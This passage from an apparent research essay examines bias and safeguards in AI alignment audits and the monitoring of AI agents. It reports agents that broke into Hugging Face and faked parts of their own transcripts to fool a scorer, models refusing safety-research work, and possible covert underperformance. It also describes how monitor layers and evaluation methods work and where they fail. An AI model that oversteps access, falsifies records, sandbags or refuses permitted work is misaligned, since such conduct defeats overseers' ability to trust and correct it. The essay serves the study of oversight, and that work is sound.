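If a suspicious brief raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, the share of accusations that are correct falls from about 30% to 17%. The brief might also help the audit find more of the flawed models, but even a 90% detection rate would raise that share only to 19%.

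The results of the saboteur game can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 78%. At that rate, an accusation would provide almost no evidence that a model has a hidden goal, because about 5% of the accused models would have one, the same share as before the audit.

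## Which safeguards do developers and outside evaluators use now?

Developers and outside evaluators now check some of their tools' findings by a second method and test some monitors on incidents they already understand. It is much harder to find out whether a second reviewer ever worked without knowing the first reviewer's verdict, or whether auditors recorded an initial judgement before learning more about the case.

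### Who audits, and what do they know beforehand?

Anthropic and OpenAI audit their own models before release and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and known problems. Outside evaluators contribute to some of these cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. That card covers an automated audit of the model's behaviour, tests of its internal workings, a capabilities report by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

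An outside evaluator's agreement is stronger evidence if the evaluator reached it before hearing the developer's view. Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and adds that METR's findings were consistent with this rating. That consistency is weaker evidence if METR had already seen Anthropic's assessment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR of incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The same post attributed the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR's reviewers would therefore know the developer's conclusion before they started, like the experts who confirmed the FBI's false match. Anthropic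 had a good reason to publish its security fixes quickly, but it could have withheld its explanation until METR had finished.

METR had already investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They had to know about the break-in to investigate it, but OpenAI also influenced where they looked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, notes that OpenAI had defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and METR kept mostly to those dates. A company that sets the dates can unintentionally leave out earlier warning signs.

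The UK AISI's auditors also knew what they were looking for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as the research's direction or their own involvement in training themselves. An auditor determined to find sabotage could have counted these refusals as examples, but Souly and colleagues reported them separately. This is mildly reassuring about false accusations, though it can't show whether the auditors missed anything.

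Some information from a developer is task-relevant, meaning that an evaluator needs it to interpret the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's written reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But this information comes from a company that wants to release its model. METR could record its own reading of the results before seeing the developer's answers, then show how far the answers changed it.

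### Checking a tool's findings by another method

The best documented checks come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to diagnose unwanted behaviour and to look for cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They then checked the findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts is the more independent check because the auditor predicts a change in behaviour and then sees whether it happens, while the output of another interpretability tool may be just as easy to over-interpret.

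Anthropic now routinely measures a model's unspoken thoughts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the Mythos 5.2 card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for internal states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means the state is absent from the tools' readouts. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice.

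| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The scale keeps a judge from counting every passing thought about a test, but the judge must still interpret whether a thought led to a choice. NLA descriptions almost never included such a link in the CHIVE experiments, so a judge who reads similar descriptions may often have to infer it. If Anthropic used the same investigator and judge throughout, the rise from 32% to 43% is easier to trust than the 43% itself, because a constant bias would affect all four scores. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would behave worse outside a test.

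Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their tests were. They used Petri with their own software, which imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and then tested whether the models could tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use. No model could do so reliably. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. This check does not address possible bias in the person or model reading the transcripts.

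OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later to explain which tests it had built after training the model. A model can learn to pass a test that resembles its training, so good results on tests built afterwards are better evidence. OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Transformer reports that OpenAI had a particular reason for caution: if the model covertly underperformed, the company wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

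METR had the fewest ways to check its findings at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) lists METR's evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' written reasoning, and the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that they had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. It also could not send new prompts to the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

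Henry also notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages. This shows only that METR did not report reading the model's activations. The lack of access is firmer evidence, because METR could not have rerun the main model with different prompts without being able to query it. Henry argues that investigators need tools for reading a model's internal states, because the model can edit a transcript more easily than it can edit those states. He concedes that the tools are immature, quoting Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which judged in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents.

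### Activation tools and AI models as monitors

Outside its audits, Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the rates of confabulation that other researchers have measured.

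Lindsey also explains why the team is continuing. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As transcripts become less informative, auditors will have to rely more on activation tools. Lindsey adds that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. By the time auditors ask an activation oracle about this, they usually have a theory about the answer, so they need to word the question carefully. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

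OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents in layers. The first layer is activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They are followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. If each layer passes on only the cases it finds suspicious, the next layer can infer that any case it receives was already judged suspicious. The remedy, as in fingerprint verification, is to mix in some cases that the earlier layer cleared.

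OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which are known-answer tests if the monitor has no information about the outcome. It also audits its current internal traffic. Its present system for monitoring written reasoning was not running during the Hugging Face break-in. According to the company's report on the break-in, which Henry quotes, that system would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. This is encouraging only if the system rarely raises false alarms, because a monitor that raised a false alarm every hour would also have caught the agents.

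Some outside evaluators want to test such monitors from inside the company. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover all internal uses of a model and would detect an agent running without authorisation. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Starting from the developer's claim tells the evaluator what to expect, but it also commits the developer to a statement that the evidence can contradict.

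### Which safeguards are missing, and which are only unreported?

The table shows whether the accounts above include a clear case of someone using each safeguard, and a clear case of someone not using it. A dash means the accounts include no such case. A safeguard with two dashes may or may not have been used, since an organisation may use a safeguard without describing it.

| Safeguard | Used | Not used |
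|---|---|---|
| Auditors from outside the developer | UK AISI case study; METR at OpenAI | – |
| Auditors unaware of the suspected behaviour | – | UK AISI case study; METR at OpenAI |
| Tool findings checked by a second method | NLA findings on Claude Opus 4.6 | – |
| New tests on the model under investigation | Claude Opus 4.6; UK AISI case study | METR at OpenAI (main model) |
| Tests with known answers | OpenAI's monitors; Anthropic's saboteur game | – |
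| Blind second review | – | – |
| First judgement recorded before further information | – | – |

Both groups needed to know what they were investigating, so the "not used" entries in the second row are not failures. A separate judge who read the transcripts without that knowledge would still have been useful.

The last two rows matter most for contextual bias. The checks on Opus 4.6 show that an auditor can confirm a finding, but they don't show how many innocent explanations the auditor discarded before reaching it. A record of the auditor's first judgements would show how many.

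Fixing a threshold in advance is a related safeguard. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to fall short of its next biological risk threshold without making clear what score would have crossed it. That judgement concerns the model's capabilities rather than its goals, but the same problem arises in an alignment audit. If nobody has said beforehand what would count as a hidden goal, the amount of evidence required can shift to favour whichever conclusion is convenient.

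### What reporting standards ask auditors to disclose

A reporting standard could at least require auditors to state which safeguards they used. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Audit Cards*, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card would describe who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

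Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

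Outside evaluators were no more open about themselves than developers were. Their seven reports average 0.57 for the identity of the auditors, compared with 0.85 for the developers' 13, and all seven scored zero for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The reports are old for this field, and the scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for review. This rule is sensible because it rewards auditors for saying when they did not do something instead of leaving it unmentioned.

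The proposal covers an auditor's prior knowledge only indirectly. Under "identity", Staufer and colleagues ask for auditors' expertise, track record and "positionality", meaning how their own position might shape their view. Under "assumptions", they ask which threats the auditors had in mind. An auditor could answer all of this without disclosing that the developer had named a suspected goal before the audit began. They also ask for a description of the set-up but leave the details to guidance on each type of evaluation, so an auditor could name an LLM judge without disclosing its prompt.

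Both gaps would be easy to fill. One line could state that the auditor knew of a suspected preference for Northwind before reading any transcript, and an appendix could include the exact text each model received. Regulators are unlikely to require this soon, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 21 governance frameworks they examined lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

### Obstacles to adoption

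The most obvious obstacle is time. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. METR's three investigators had at most 18 working days combined at OpenAI. To read all 1,300 transcripts once, each would have had to read about 72 a day, with no time left for a second reading by someone else. A tight schedule is a good reason to limit blind review to a sample, but not to skip recording first judgements, which takes minutes, or running an LLM judge in separate sessions, which a program can do overnight.

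Staffing is harder to fix because small forensic laboratories often have nobody to spare as a case manager, and in AI the people who could fill that role often built the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed NLAs and also reported what NLAs found in Opus 4.6. Their team included Jack Lindsey and Samuel Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game. Builders know a tool's quirks best, which helps them spot confabulation, but they also have a stake in its success. A small team can still divide the work by having one member prepare the transcripts and another, who has not heard the suspicion, read them. However, colleagues who share an office and a chat channel will find it difficult to keep the suspicion from each other.

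Test cases must look real as well as being officially secret. Analysts in Houston recognised some of the made-up cases even though police officers helped to disguise them. An AI developer that hid test models among its real ones would need similar help from the people who train its models, and they are few and busy before a release.

Examiners may also resist blinding. Kukucka and colleagues found that fewer than half of the examiners they surveyed supported blind testing. AI auditors may be more receptive because researchers in their field routinely test models for bias, but nobody seems to have surveyed the auditors.

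Confidentiality limits who can review an audit. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, so readers must trust METR about what they cannot see. Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive details and suggest describing auditors' backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate. Where a non-disclosure agreement rules out an outside reviewer, they suggest using experts from the same organisation who took no part in the evaluation. Those experts could also review blind if they received the raw transcripts before the report.
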